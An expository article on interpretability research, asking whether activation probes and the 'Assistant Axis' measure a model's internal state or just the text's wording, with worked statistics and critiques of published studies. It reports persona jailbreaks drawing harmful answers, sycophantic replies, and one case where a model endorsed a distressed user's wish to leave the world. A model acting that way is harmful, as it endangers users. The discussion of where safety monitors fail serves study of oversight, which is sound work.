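# Does an activation readout measure a language model's state or the text it is reading?

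## What an activation readout measures, and how text enters it

An activation readout is a number that researchers compute from a language model's internal state while the model processes a text. They use readouts to estimate how far a model is acting as the helpful assistant its developers trained, whether a concept such as desperation is active in it, or whether it is likely to deceive. Taking a readout at every turn of a conversation gives a curve. Each turn also brings new words, often a new topic, and sometimes a new format. Any of these can change the readout, so a drop in the curve does not by itself show that something about the model has changed.

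### From text to activations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. To write a reply, it picks one, appends it to the sequence and repeats. A chat is one long sequence containing the operator's instructions, the user's messages and the model's earlier replies, with marker tokens to show whose turn it is.

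Inside the model each token becomes a vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out what a layer does. An attention block gathers information from the current position and the ones before it. A feed-forward block then transforms the vector at that position alone. Both blocks add their output to the vector instead of replacing it:

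vector after the layer = vector before it + attention output + feed-forward output

This running sum is the residual stream, and an activation is its value at one token and one layer.

Attention works only backwards, so an activation can reflect anything earlier in the conversation but nothing later. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out that only the last position has access to the whole input, which makes it a natural place to take a reading. In a chat, that position is often the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply begins. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) take some of their readings at this "Assistant colon" in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*.

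### Directions, probes and the per-turn score

To read a concept from activations, researchers need a direction, a fixed vector that represents the concept. They usually compute it by averaging the activations over texts where the concept is present, doing the same for texts where it is absent, and taking the difference of the two means. The sets of texts can be small. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds its direction from 16 pairs of prompts.

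The alternative is a trained linear probe. Here an algorithm looks for the weights that best separate the labelled examples, and the probe has the form that *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) gives:

f(h) = σ(w·h + b)

where h is the activation, w the learned direction, b a constant, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Geometrically the two methods do the same thing. Each measures how far an activation lies along one line in a space of thousands of dimensions, and ignores the rest.

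The arithmetic is easy to follow with vectors of three numbers. Suppose that the mean activation over a model's ordinary replies is (4, 1, 3), and that over replies in which it plays a pirate, a ghost or a poet the mean is (2, 2, 1). The difference, (2, −1, 2), is an "assistant-like" direction v. The dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so a token with activation (3, 0, 2) has a projection score of 3×2 + 0×(−1) + 2×2 = 10. The per-turn score is the mean over the n tokens of a turn:

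score(turn) = (h₁·v + h₂·v + … + hₙ·v) / n

A turn whose three tokens have activations (3, 0, 2), (1, 2, 1) and (2, 1, 0) gets 10, 2 and 3, hence a score of 5. If the next turn has (0, 3, 1), (1, 2, 0) and (0, 2, 0), its tokens get −1, 0 and −2, and the score falls to −1. (Many researchers first divide v by its own length, here 3. That rescales every score alike.)

The score loses much of the information in the activations, because quite different states can produce the same score. The average activation in the first turn is (2, 1, 1), which scores 5, but a turn with an average of (1, 1, 2) would also score 5.

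The example also shows one way text can affect the readout. Suppose the middle entry rises only with emotional vocabulary. The pirates and poets used more of it than the ordinary replies, 2 against 1, so the subtraction gave that entry a weight of −1. If the middle entry were 3 higher at every token of the first turn and the other entries stayed the same, the score would drop from 5 to 2, though only the vocabulary had changed. Real directions have the same weakness. Sofroniew and colleagues found that confounds unrelated to emotion sometimes influenced activation along their emotion vectors. They ran the model on emotionally neutral transcripts, found the main patterns of variation in its activations, and removed those patterns from the vectors. They think some confounds from the dataset probably remain.

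A readout also depends on which tokens it uses. In five of the six models in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, a reading at the prompt's last token separated test prompts from deployment prompts best in the middle to late layers. In the sixth, Nemotron3-49B, the same reading worked only in the first few layers and was near chance after that, so the paper also reports an average over all the prompt's tokens for that model. An average over a reply can mislead because it mixes tokens of code, pleasantries and punctuation in proportions that change from turn to turn.

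### The activations are a function of the tokens

After training, a model's weights are fixed, so its activations depend only on the tokens, as long as nobody edits the activations during a run. The starting vector at each position depends on the token there and its place in the sequence. Each layer then applies a fixed calculation to the vectors at that position and earlier ones. The activation at position t, at any layer, is therefore a function of tokens 1 to t.

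Chance affects only which token the model samples next. Running the finished transcript through the same weights therefore gives the same activations, apart from rounding differences between machines. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, replayed a model's own generated tokens this way and reproduced the probe scores.

The text can also be recovered from the activations. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that, for standard models with randomly initialised weights, two different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token, and that ordinary training preserves this property. Exceptions have to be deliberately engineered, for example by giving two vocabulary items the same starting vector. The paper reports no collisions in billions of comparisons on six models, and its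 algorithm recovers the exact input text from the activations at all positions of a layer. The full activation therefore retains the wording along with whatever else the model has computed, while a single projection score keeps far less, as the example showed.

A given model therefore has no state independent of the text, so "the model's state apart from the text" cannot refer to one. Every per-turn score is a function of the transcript, and a text-only classifier, which takes the transcript as input but not the activations, is an attempt to approximate that function. A powerful enough classifier would match it exactly, since a copy of the model with the probe attached is itself a text-only classifier.

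Finding that text predicts a score therefore does little to settle whether the score measures the model's state or the text. How simple the predictor is matters more. If counting words does nearly as well as reading activations, there is little reason to think the score measures anything deeper. How much of the text the predictor gets also matters. A probe can beat a classifier that is given only the user's latest message merely because the activations also reflect the operator's instructions, the earlier turns and any hidden reasoning.

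Experiments can still determine which features of the text affect the score and whether the model goes on to use whatever the score measures.

### Four readings of a score

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts scientists' uses of "representation" into three levels. At the most permissive level, any internal state that carries information about a thing represents it, as heart rate represents excitement. The middle level requires that the information be relevant to the system's goals or in a format the system could use, and researchers often take successful linear decoding as a sign of this. The strictest level requires that the system actually use the information. At the most permissive level, the content of a state is ambiguous. For example, a cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one simultaneously represents an edge in the image,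 a boundary between objects and a bit of texture.

A projection score has the same ambiguity. If a score labeled "desperate" rises during a conversation, it may reflect the wording, the topic, the model's representation of how a speaker feels, or the model's own disposition, meaning its tendency to behave a certain way next. It may reflect several of these at once, but each requires different evidence.

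The simplest explanation of a readout is that it reflects the text's wording, and wording can explain more than one might expect. Barenholtz (2026) notes in *World Properties without World Models* that a story about grief shares vocabulary with other stories about grief even if the word "grief" never appears, so filtering for telltale words is a weak safeguard. He tests how much wording can explain with static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector regardless of context. For 39,585 places around the world, he averaged the vectors of the words in each place's name, ignoring word order. These averages predicted the places' coordinates with an R² (the share of variance that a predictor accounts for) of 0.50 to 0.59. Probes on Llama-2 models reached 0.88 to 0.91, so simple word associations leave much unexplained, but they achieved more than half of the probes' R² without any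 processing of context. Evidence that a conversational score reflects wording would be that word-level features reproduce it and that it changes when a paraphrase alters the words but keeps the meaning.

A score for topic or meaning should stay about the same when the text is paraphrased, for example from "My father died in April" to "We lost Dad this spring". It should also change when a small edit changes the sense, as when "the tumour is benign" becomes "the tumour is malignant". A probe that passes both tests may still have learned a feature that is only related to the intended concept. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses probes for truth that failed on negated sentences, apparently because they had learned another feature that correlated with truth in the training data. The paper also notes that not every correlation is spurious. Cells in the visual cortex respond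 to patterns of light on the retina, yet the brain processes their signals as information about objects.

A score for a speaker's state must distinguish whose state it is. A user in mourning, a user who describes a neighbour in mourning and an assistant that voices sorrow may all use similar words. If the score represents the user's grief, it should be high in the first case, low in the second and unaffected by the assistant's sorrow in the third. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) reports that researchers have found separate representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the emotion of the present speaker and that of the other speaker. But Sofroniew and colleagues caution that their main emotion vectors reflect whichever emotion is relevant at a given token and do not by themselves persistently track any one party, including the assistant. A representation should also be capable of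 error, which is one of three criteria, along with information and use, that *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) takes from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. For example, if a user convincingly feigns despair, a score for the user's state should rise even though the user is not in despair.

Disposition is the most demanding reading, because it is a claim about what the model will do next. The natural test is to continue several conversations with the same request and see whether the earlier scores predict the responses. Even if they do, the model may not be using the measured quantity, since the same text may affect both the score and the behaviour. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network that contains decodable information it doesn't use. The network takes three numbers, i, j and k, computes the intermediate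 values i + j, i + j + k and k, and adds them with weights 0, 1 and 0 to produce its output. For the input 3, 4, 2, the intermediate values are 7, 9 and 2, and the output is 9. A probe on the first value recovers i + j perfectly, but changing that value from 7 to 100 would leave the output at 9.

To find out whether a language model uses a direction, researchers have to intervene, usually by steering, which adds the direction to the activations during a run. If behaviour changes, the direction can affect behaviour. This doesn't by itself show that the smaller, natural variation in the score from turn to turn also affects behaviour.

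### Content as confounder and as cause

Suppose a user spends four turns on a failing piece of code and then writes that their father died last week and they no longer see the point of finishing. On the reply, the "assistant-like" score falls from 5 to −1, much as the Assistant Axis of Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, drifts in therapy-like conversations. At least these explanations compete:

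- The user's emotional words, which the reply's tokens attend to, pull the score down directly.
- The reply consists of condolences in plain prose where the previous one had code and bullet points, and the direction is sensitive to style.
- The topic is now bereavement, and any text about bereavement scores low, whoever wrote it.
- The model represents the user as distressed, or the assistant character as sorrowful, and the direction overlaps with that representation.
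- The conversation has grown longer, and scores sink with length.
- The model has become less disposed to act as an assistant, and would now respond differently to, say, a request for dangerous advice.

In the causal picture behind the list, content affects the score both directly and through the model's disposition. Disposition also affects later behaviour. Content affects behaviour directly too, because a question about grief calls for a different answer from a question about code, whatever the model's disposition.

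Content is a confounder in testing whether the score responds to disposition, because it can affect both and make them move together even if they are not otherwise linked. The standard remedy is to adjust for content, for instance by predicting the score from the text and studying only the residual, the part left over. But content may also have changed the disposition, in which case the adjustment can remove a real effect. For example, vocabulary might account for 4 points of the 6-point drop and a real change in disposition for the other 2, while in a second model vocabulary accounts for all 6. If the text features in the regression identify the grief turns, the regression removes all 6 points in both cases. The residual then shows no drop for either model, and a researcher who concludes that disposition played no part would be wrong about the first.

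A residual that survives could reflect the model's disposition, or it could reflect wording that the predictor was too crude to capture. A perfect predictor would leave no residual, because the activations are a function of the tokens.

*A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2024) defines a "bad control" as a variable that, when added to a regression, moves the coefficient away from the effect the analyst wants to estimate. Here the bad control is a mediator, a variable on the path from cause to effect. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) calls the bias from adjusting for a mediator over-control bias. According to *Regression and Causality* (2020), this adjustment is a problem when the analyst wants the total effect. An analyst who wants only a direct effect may have reason to hold the mediator fixed.

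Conversations make this trap easy to fall into because text has several roles in the causal diagram. *LLM-Driven Treatment Effect Estimation Under Inference Time Text Confounding* (2025) surveys earlier work in which text serves as treatment, mediator, outcome or confounder. In a chat, the user's message is both a treatment and a confounder of score and behaviour. The model's reply is an outcome, because disposition shapes what the model writes, and a mediator, because the score averages over the reply's tokens. A text-only classifier that sees the reply may predict the score well because the disposition shaped the reply, so subtracting its prediction would remove the effect along with the confounding. A classifier that sees only the user's message avoids this problem, but not the one with the 6 points.

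Better evidence comes from breaking the link between content and disposition, by changing one while holding the other as still as possible. The experiments in this field use the following controls, alone or in combination:

- Predict the score, or the label it stands for, from text alone, with word counts, short word sequences or sentence embeddings as in *Structured but Silent* (2026).
- Fit the same kind of probe to arbitrary labels, a "control task" that Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Before the Word*, cites as a way to separate the probe's capacity from the content of the activations.
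- Paraphrase the text, so that the words change and the meaning does not.
- Build a content-matched contrast, in which the property of interest differs and wording and topic stay nearly the same.
- Vary the format of a prompt independently of its purpose.
- Move the same emotion or statement from the user's turn to the assistant's.
- Run one fixed transcript through models with different training.
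- Follow different conversations with the same request, and compare the responses with the earlier scores.
- Steer along the direction and watch the behaviour.
- Check whether a direction from one context still separates the same property in another.

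## The Assistant Axis: a persona score that the user's message predicts

Lu and colleagues introduced the Assistant Axis to measure how far a model is acting as the assistant its developers trained. They also tested how well the user's latest message predicts the reply's score on the axis, and found that it accounts for more than half of the variance. It is not obvious whether this result counts against the axis, and the same difficulty already appears in the simpler method they built on.

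### Persona vectors

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) extracted directions for character traits such as sycophancy, the habit of flattering the user and agreeing with them. Lu and colleagues reused the pipeline for 240 traits. A language model first writes five pairs of system prompts, which are instructions that come before the conversation. For impoliteness, one prompt in each pair tells the model to be harsh and the other tells it to stay polite. The model under study answers the same questions under both prompts, and a separate judge model rates each answer for the trait from 0 to 100.

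Researchers then discard the cases where the instructions didn't work. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), which builds a vector for altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B, keeps a pair of answers only if the altruistic answer scores at least 50 and the other scores below 50. The persona vector is the difference between the mean activations of the two sets of answers.

The recipe needs little more than a description of the trait, and *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) applies it to 53 traits. Because both sets of answers respond to the same questions, the subtraction cancels much of the topic, but it doesn't cancel the wording. Harsh answers contain harsh words, so a vector for impoliteness can easily point partly towards rude vocabulary.

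Researchers monitor a prompt by projecting the activations it produces onto the vector. *Neural Transparency* (2025) tested such scores on system prompts that a language model had written to express a trait at one of five levels, with five prompts per level. The level explained 73 to 90% of the variance in the score for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity, 56 to 57% for sycophancy and encouragement, and 34% for hallucination. The paper treats the close fits as validation, but the test compares the score with the instruction, not with the model's later behavior. A score that registered only how strongly the prompt was worded would also pass.

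Comparing the score with behaviour is better, but a high correlation can still mislead if the prompts are of very different kinds. Suppose three prompts telling a model to flatter the user get sycophancy scores of 9, 10 and 11, and the answers are rated 80, 90 and 80 for sycophancy. Three prompts telling it to be blunt get scores of 1, 2 and 3, and their answers are rated 10, 20 and 10. Score and behaviour correlate at 0.97 over all six prompts, but at zero within each group of three. The score separates prompts to flatter from prompts to be blunt, which anyone could do by reading them, but it doesn't predict which of two prompts to flatter will have more effect. A monitor is useful mainly where the trait isn't obvious from the prompt, so the relevant correlation is the one within a single kind of prompt.

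### Building the axis

Lu and colleagues studied whole characters rather than traits. They used Claude Sonnet 4 to help write 275 roles, including a gamer, an oracle and a hive, and five system prompts for each. Three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, answered 240 questions under each prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role. One question was "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?" A judge model sorted the answers by whether the model had played the role fully, partly or not at all. The researchers then averaged the activations over the answers' tokens to get a vector for each role. To represent the default assistant, they had the models answer the same questions with no system prompt or with a neutral one, such as "Respond as yourself".

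The researchers then ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In all three models the leading direction had bards, ghosts and other fantastical characters at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The default assistant sat almost at the edge. On a scale where the most extreme roles mark 0 and 1, it was 0.03 from the nearer end of the leading component, against 0.27 to 0.50 on the other nine components they checked. This suggested a more direct definition:

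Assistant Axis = mean default activation − mean of the vectors for fully played roles

At the middle layer, the axis has a cosine similarity of more than 0.71 with the leading component. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.) A high score means an assistant-like persona.

As with persona vectors, the comparison is between different answers to the same questions. A pirate's answer differs from the default one in vocabulary, rhythm and the experiences the speaker claims to have had. In Qwen, the traits that point away from the assistant end include "enigmatic" and "dramatic", which describe a way of writing at least as much as a character. Lu and colleagues also found that their persona components capture 19.4 to 33.6% of the variation in 18,777 ordinary chat replies, and they think the remainder likely holds information about content and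 syntax. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that the persona components themselves are free of content.

Lu and colleagues also fed the base version of Gemma, which has had no training as an assistant, the answers that the chat version had written in its various roles. The leading component was nearly the same, with a cosine similarity of 0.93. They infer that models acquire these axes of character from their pretraining text. The result also means that a model with no assistant persona of its own produces much the same direction just by processing the transcripts.

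The direction does affect behaviour. Jailbreaks that assign the model a harmful persona drew harmful answers 65.3 to 88.5% of the time. Steering towards the assistant end lowered the rate significantly, as did activation capping, which raises the projection to a fixed minimum whenever it falls lower. The best settings cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without hurting performance on four capability benchmarks. A direction that only registered vocabulary would be unlikely to have this effect, although an intervention of that size differs from the score's movement in an ordinary conversation.

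### Drift over fifteen turns

Lu and colleagues used simulated users to generate ordinary conversations in four domains: coding, writing, therapy-like talk, and philosophical discussion of AI. They wrote five user characters for each domain, and a language model supplied 20 topics per character, giving 100 conversations per domain of up to 15 turns each. One character in the therapy domain is a perfectionist graduate student who talks to language models late at night, when no therapist is available. Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 took turns playing the users so that the result would not depend on the quirks of one simulator. The three target models had no system prompt.

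At each turn, the researchers averaged the activations of all the replies in a domain and projected the average onto the axis. In coding conversations the score stayed in the assistant's usual range, but in therapy and philosophy it fell well below that range for all three models and all three simulators. Llama drifted most in philosophy. Gemma also drifted somewhat in writing, which the researchers attributed to users who asked for particular creative voices. Anthropic, where several of the researchers work, presents the axis as a way to detect when a model begins to drift towards another character.

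Using three simulators rules out an artefact specific to one of them, but all three were instructed to play a human "for the purpose of evoking interesting persona behavior", so the conversations may be more provocative than real ones. A larger problem is that the curves compare conversations with different user messages. A user asking about unit tests and one asking what it feels like to be a language model send different messages from the start, and the difference has usually grown by the tenth message. The fall in the curve could come from something that builds up in the model or from user messages that grow more intense.

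### What the latest message predicts

To find out what moves the score, the researchers took 15,000 user messages from these conversations and computed an embedding of each, a list of numbers that summarises the text's meaning. The embeddings came from a separate small model, so they contained no activations of the target models. The researchers then used ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights, to predict each reply's score from the embedding of the message before it. R² was 0.53 to 0.77, depending on the model. When they used the same embeddings to predict how much the score had changed since the previous reply, R² was 0.10. They conclude that the model's position on the axis depends mostly on the most recent message and much less on its previous position.

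"The Assistant Axis" also grouped the messages by type. Bounded tasks, technical questions, requests to edit a text and practical how-to questions kept the score high. The score fell after messages that pressed the model to reflect on its own workings or describe its experience, after emotional disclosures, and after requests for a specific authorial voice.

One interpretation is that the score simply follows the text's content. The best evidence for this comes from requests for a particular voice. A model that makes a paragraph "rougher, more ironic" at a user's request is doing what an assistant should do, yet such requests belong to the group that lowers the score. Content could explain this, because the reply is ironic prose and the axis came from a contrast between plain answers and theatrical ones.

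On the other reading, the content changes the persona. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, describe language models as adopting whatever persona suits the context. If they are right, a persona score should be predictable from the context, and a low R² would have been more worrying. One of Lu and colleagues' case studies fits this account. They told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and its score dropped. Questions about the broker's background lowered the score further, and requests for explanations raised it. After enough explanations, the score returned to the assistant's range. When the user then asked about obtaining a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the runs, although it had consistently answered the earlier unethical requests. This was a single conversation, and the passport question differs from the questions about insider trading, so the question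 itself may partly explain the refusals.

The regression can't distinguish between the two readings, since both imply a high R² for the level of the score. Part of that R² may also be trivial, because the regression pools the four domains, and an embedding that only distinguished coding from therapy would already predict a good deal of the variation in the score.

The low figure for the change is harder to interpret than it seems. Suppose the score has no memory at all, so that each reply's score is a part predicted by the latest message plus unrelated noise. Set the variance of the score to 1, with 0.65 of it predicted and 0.35 noise, and let ρ be the correlation between the predicted parts of two successive turns. The change from one reply to the next then has a variance of 1.3(1 − ρ) + 0.7, and the predicted part of the latest turn accounts for this share of it:

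R² for the change = 0.65(1 − ρ)² / (1.3(1 − ρ) + 0.7)

Successive messages in a conversation are usually about the same thing. With ρ at 0.55, the share is 0.10, whereas it would be about a third if the messages had nothing in common and ρ were 0. A score that depends only on the latest message would therefore produce both reported figures if successive messages were moderately similar, and so would a persona that adjusts immediately to each message.

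The figures fit less well with what the word "drift" suggests, that each upsetting message moves the model further from its previous position. If that were so, the message should predict the change in position better than the position itself. Very noisy changes could hide this pattern, so the evidence is not decisive. A more direct test would add the previous reply's score to the regression and check whether it improves on the prediction from the latest message alone. An even better test would put the same message at the end of a coding conversation and a conversation about grief. Any difference between the two scores would have to come from the earlier turns, though it could still reflect their content.

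### Harmful answers on the next turn

Lu and colleagues did test whether the score is related to later behaviour, but in a different set of conversations. They combined 275 role prompts with 10 innocuous questions to get 2,750 opening turns, and recorded the score of each first reply. They then followed every opening with each of 440 harmful questions, such as a request for ransomware strategies, and counted how often the answer was harmful. Harmful answers were more common when the first reply scored closer to the role-playing end. The correlation between the first-reply score and the rate of harmful answers was 0.39 to 0.52 in absolute value, so in a linear fit the score accounts for 15 to 27% of the variance in that rate.

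The design removes some of the content confound. Every opening is paired with the same 440 questions, so differences in the wording of the harmful request can't explain the correlation. The first answer's subject can't explain it either, because it is unrelated to the request. But the role prompt is still in the context when the model reads the harmful question. "You are a demon" lowers the first score and also prompts the model to answer the second question as a demon would, so the correlation could be just as high if the model made no use of the measured quantity.

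The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant on the axis, but the demon gives more harmful answers. The score misses this difference, even though a single word in the prompt is enough to distinguish the two roles. Someone who saw only the role names and guessed which characters would help a criminal might well predict the harm better than the score does.

Lu and colleagues interpret the axis as measuring departure from the assistant, which makes harmful characters possible but not certain. Their data fit this reading, since openings near the assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers. A high score is therefore more informative than a low one. A low score indicates only that the model is no longer answering in its default voice, and anything more has to be learned from the text.

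The openings also instruct the model to play a role, so the experiment doesn't show whether the drift in the therapy conversations makes models less safe. Testing that would require continuing those conversations with the same harmful requests. The case studies come closer to this test. In one, a distressed user grew attached to Llama, the score fell, and the model ended up endorsing the user's wish to leave the world behind. When the researchers replayed the user's messages with activation capping, the model's replies acknowledged the distress and suggested contact with other people. Replaying the messages holds the user's side of the text fixed, which is a strength. But these are a few chosen conversations, and the researchers had checked their capping settings against them before choosing the final ones.

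### Adjusting the correlation for text

The obvious next step is to ask how much of the correlation between score and behaviour is left after an adjustment for text. The tool for this is partial correlation, the correlation between the parts of two quantities that a third does not predict. With s for the score, b for the behaviour and t for the text-based prediction of the score, it is

partial r = (r_sb − r_st × r_tb) / √((1 − r_st²)(1 − r_tb²))

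In an invented case with values in the middle of the reported ranges, score and behaviour correlate at 0.45 and text predicts 65% of the score's variance, so r_st is √0.65, or about 0.81. The calculation also needs the correlation between the text prediction and the behaviour. If that is 0.40, the numerator is 0.45 − 0.81 × 0.40, about 0.13, and the denominator is √(0.35 × 0.84), about 0.54. The partial correlation is then about 0.24. If it is 0.50, the partial correlation is about 0.09.

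| Text prediction's correlation with behaviour | Partial correlation of score and behaviour | Variance in behaviour explained by text alone | Explained by text and score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.24 | 16% | 21% |
| 0.50 | 0.09 | 25% | 26% |
| 0.56 | 0.00 | 31% | 31% |

A modest change in one number therefore determines whether the score adds something or next to nothing, and that number is missing for the Assistant Axis. Lu and colleagues measured the other two numbers, but they measured the R² in the simulated chats and the correlation with harm in the role-play openings. Because these are different conversations, the two results can't simply go into the formula.

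A remainder of 0.24 would show that the score carries information about behaviour that this text prediction lacks. That information could still come from the text rather than the model's disposition, because the prediction uses an embedding of only the latest message, which omits the system prompt and all earlier turns. The prediction is also fitted to the score, and a classifier trained directly on behaviour would learn that demons behave worse than angels, which might leave less for the score to add.

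A remainder of 0.09 would show that the score adds little to the text prediction for forecasting behaviour. It wouldn't show that the score measures only text, because over-control bias could also produce a remainder that small.

The 2,750 openings contain only 275 roles, and openings that share a role are not independent observations. If each role counts as one observation, the standard error of a partial correlation is about 0.06. A partial correlation of 0.09 would then be hard to distinguish from zero, whereas 0.24 would be about four standard errors above it.

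### Later work with the axis

Several works from 2026 rebuild the axis, use it or examine related questions, but none of those discussed here reruns the drift curves. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) come closest to a replication in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*. With only 30 roles and 50 questions, they obtained an axis for Qwen3-32B with a cosine similarity of 0.964 to the published one. Their own two independent runs had a similarity of 0.969, so the direction itself is easy to reproduce.

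They then had the model answer translated questions in 30 other languages, with no system prompt and no role, and projected the average activations onto the English axis. The default assistant scored below the threshold used in Lu and colleagues' capping method in all 30 languages, but above it in English. Languages with less web text tended to score lower (ρ = 0.831). A monitor that uses one threshold for all languages could therefore flag an ordinary Swahili conversation as a departure from the assistant persona.

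This looks like strong evidence that surface text moves the score, because a translation changes the words but is supposed to keep the meaning. Yoo and colleagues suggest instead that the default assistant really is closer to role-play in languages with little training data, and they point out that jailbreaks are known to succeed more often in these languages. Both explanations could be true. No human checked the translations, but translation errors alone are unlikely to have put all 30 languages on the same side of the threshold.

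*Many Are My Names* (2026) adds individual features to a model's activations and measures how far each one moves a score on a similar axis. Adding any vector that overlaps with the axis moves the score, even if the model does nothing with that vector. The paper therefore estimates this passive contribution at every layer and counts only the movement beyond it. Lu and colleagues' drift curves have no similar correction for style or topic.

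The size of the axis's overlap with style is uncertain, but *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) measured the overlap for a related set of eight persona directions. On a scale from 0 to 1, these overlapped with a matching set for style at 0.182 and with one for topic at 0.097. The paper reasonably concludes that persona is mostly distinct from both, although the overlap with style is more than a hundred times what random directions would give. Even a small overlap can matter when the text varies a lot. For example, if the axis is scaled to length 1 and a change of style shifts the activations by 20 units along a direction that has a cosine similarity of 0.2 with the axis, the score changes by 4.

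In one case, the score moved but the accompanying behaviour did not depend on it. *Social Priors* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-32B in four ways on differing descriptions of AI users, and all four versions moved away from the assistant end of the published axis. Capping, which limits that movement, did not change how strongly the models endorsed the social world of their training. The fine-tuning evidently caused both the new attitudes and the lower score. This is little evidence about harmful answers, which capping did affect in Lu and colleagues' experiments, but it shows that what a model does at a low score is not necessarily explained by the score.

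A model may still drift in long coding sessions even if its score is stable in short ones. *ContextEcho* (2026) followed much longer sessions, including one of 9,643 agent steps, and judged drift by behaviour rather than by the axis. It found substantial changes in some models, mostly in how they spoke and what they said about their identity. Inserting an exchange of about 78 tokens just before the test largely restored their usual manner. This agrees with Lu and colleagues' finding that recent text matters more than the model's earlier position.

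Researchers can also look for drift in the text alone, after removing the topic. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had language models debate 20 controversial subjects for 20 turns, embedded every response, and subtracted the average embedding for its subject. When a model debated a copy of itself, its responses moved towards a region characteristic of that model, and the regions remained distinct across subjects. Much the same happened when both copies had a neutral role instead of a side to defend. The text therefore carries traces of which model wrote it even without the topic, which is a reason to exclude the model's replies when adjusting for text. Lu and colleagues' regression uses only the user's messages, but from the second turn on, those messages are responses to what the model has said.

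## Sycophancy and decision probes against text-only classifiers

Lu and colleagues used text to predict a model's score on an activation direction. With labelled examples, researchers can instead use text to predict the label that a probe is supposed to detect, such as "this reply is sycophantic". They train the probe and a text-only classifier on the same labelled examples, then compare them on the same test examples. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only insofar as it beats the text-only classifier.

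Most of these comparisons use AUROC, the chance that a classifier gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### Word counts as a rival to the probe

The usual text-only classifier combines TF-IDF with logistic regression. TF-IDF stands for "term frequency–inverse document frequency" and turns a text into a list of numbers, one for each word in the vocabulary:

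count of the word in this text × ln(number of texts / number of texts that contain the word)

A word that occurs almost everywhere therefore counts for little. If 780 of 800 replies contain "you", 200 contain "right" and 20 contain "apologies", the second factor is 0.03, 1.39 and 3.69 respectively. (Standard software adds refinements, such as damping repeated words.)

Logistic regression then takes a weighted sum of these numbers, as a linear probe does with activations, using one learned weight for each word. Suppose the weights are 1 for "right", 0.8 for "apologies" and 0 for all other words, and the constant is −2. The reply "You are right, my apologies" then scores 1.39 + 2.95 − 2 = 2.34, which corresponds to a probability of 0.91 that the reply is sycophantic.

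A classifier that only counts words ignores their order, so it gives the same score to "You are right, the Nile does not flow north" and "You are not right, the Nile does flow north", which contain the same words. Many researchers therefore also count pairs of adjacent words, which distinguishes "are right" from "not right" but doesn't help much with sarcasm or long sentences. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports that a classifier of this kind reached an AUROC of 0.83 for the sentiment of a text, against 0.97 for one that used activations, and attributes the difference to negation and sarcasm. The difference shows that the language model understands sentences better than a word counter does, but it isn't evidence about the model's own mood.

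A probe can look good because the text-only classifier it is compared with is weak. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests on a dataset where alarming words occur in both harmful and harmless requests, such as "How can I kill a person?" and "How can I kill a Python process?". The probes scored 0.878 to 0.931 on four models. Text-only classifiers scored 0.679 using single words and 0.728 using sequences of three to five characters, so the choice of text features alone changed the probes' lead by about 0.05.

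The comparison also depends on the number of labels, because small training sets favour the probe. A TF-IDF classifier has to learn from the labels that "awful" and "dreadful" are similar, whereas a language model's activations already reflect this from pretraining. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, the TF-IDF classifier for toxic language reached 0.836 with 500 labels and 0.904 with about 5,000.

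A text-only classifier can also do as well as the probe. *False Sense of Security* (2025) compared probes for malicious prompts with a simple classifier based on word counts, which classified 84 to 100% of prompts correctly, usually more than 95%. The paper infers that the probes, too, appear to rely on surface patterns. But equal accuracy alone shows only that the labels can be recovered from the words in that dataset. If nearly all the malicious prompts contain certain words, a probe that registers malice and one that registers those words will score equally well. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), which ran a text control on its own probes with identical splits, more carefully concludes that a match would have removed this piece of evidence that the probes read the internal state.

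To find out what a probe uses, researchers need examples whose wording suggests the wrong label. Tsatsos tested his probes on a second set of prompts, which included many that sound harmful but are benign. The probes flagged 29 to 42% of these as harmful, and their lead over text-only classifiers shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20. The false positives are better evidence of reliance on surface cues than a tie with the text-only classifiers would be, because they are the errors that such reliance would produce.

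### Sycophancy in Llama and Gemma

*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compares probes on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B with text-only classifiers. In each conversation, a user first makes a false claim or states a strong opinion, and an assistant disagrees. GPT-5-mini wrote both messages. The user then objects with one of ten stock phrases, such as "That's plain wrong", and the model under study replies.

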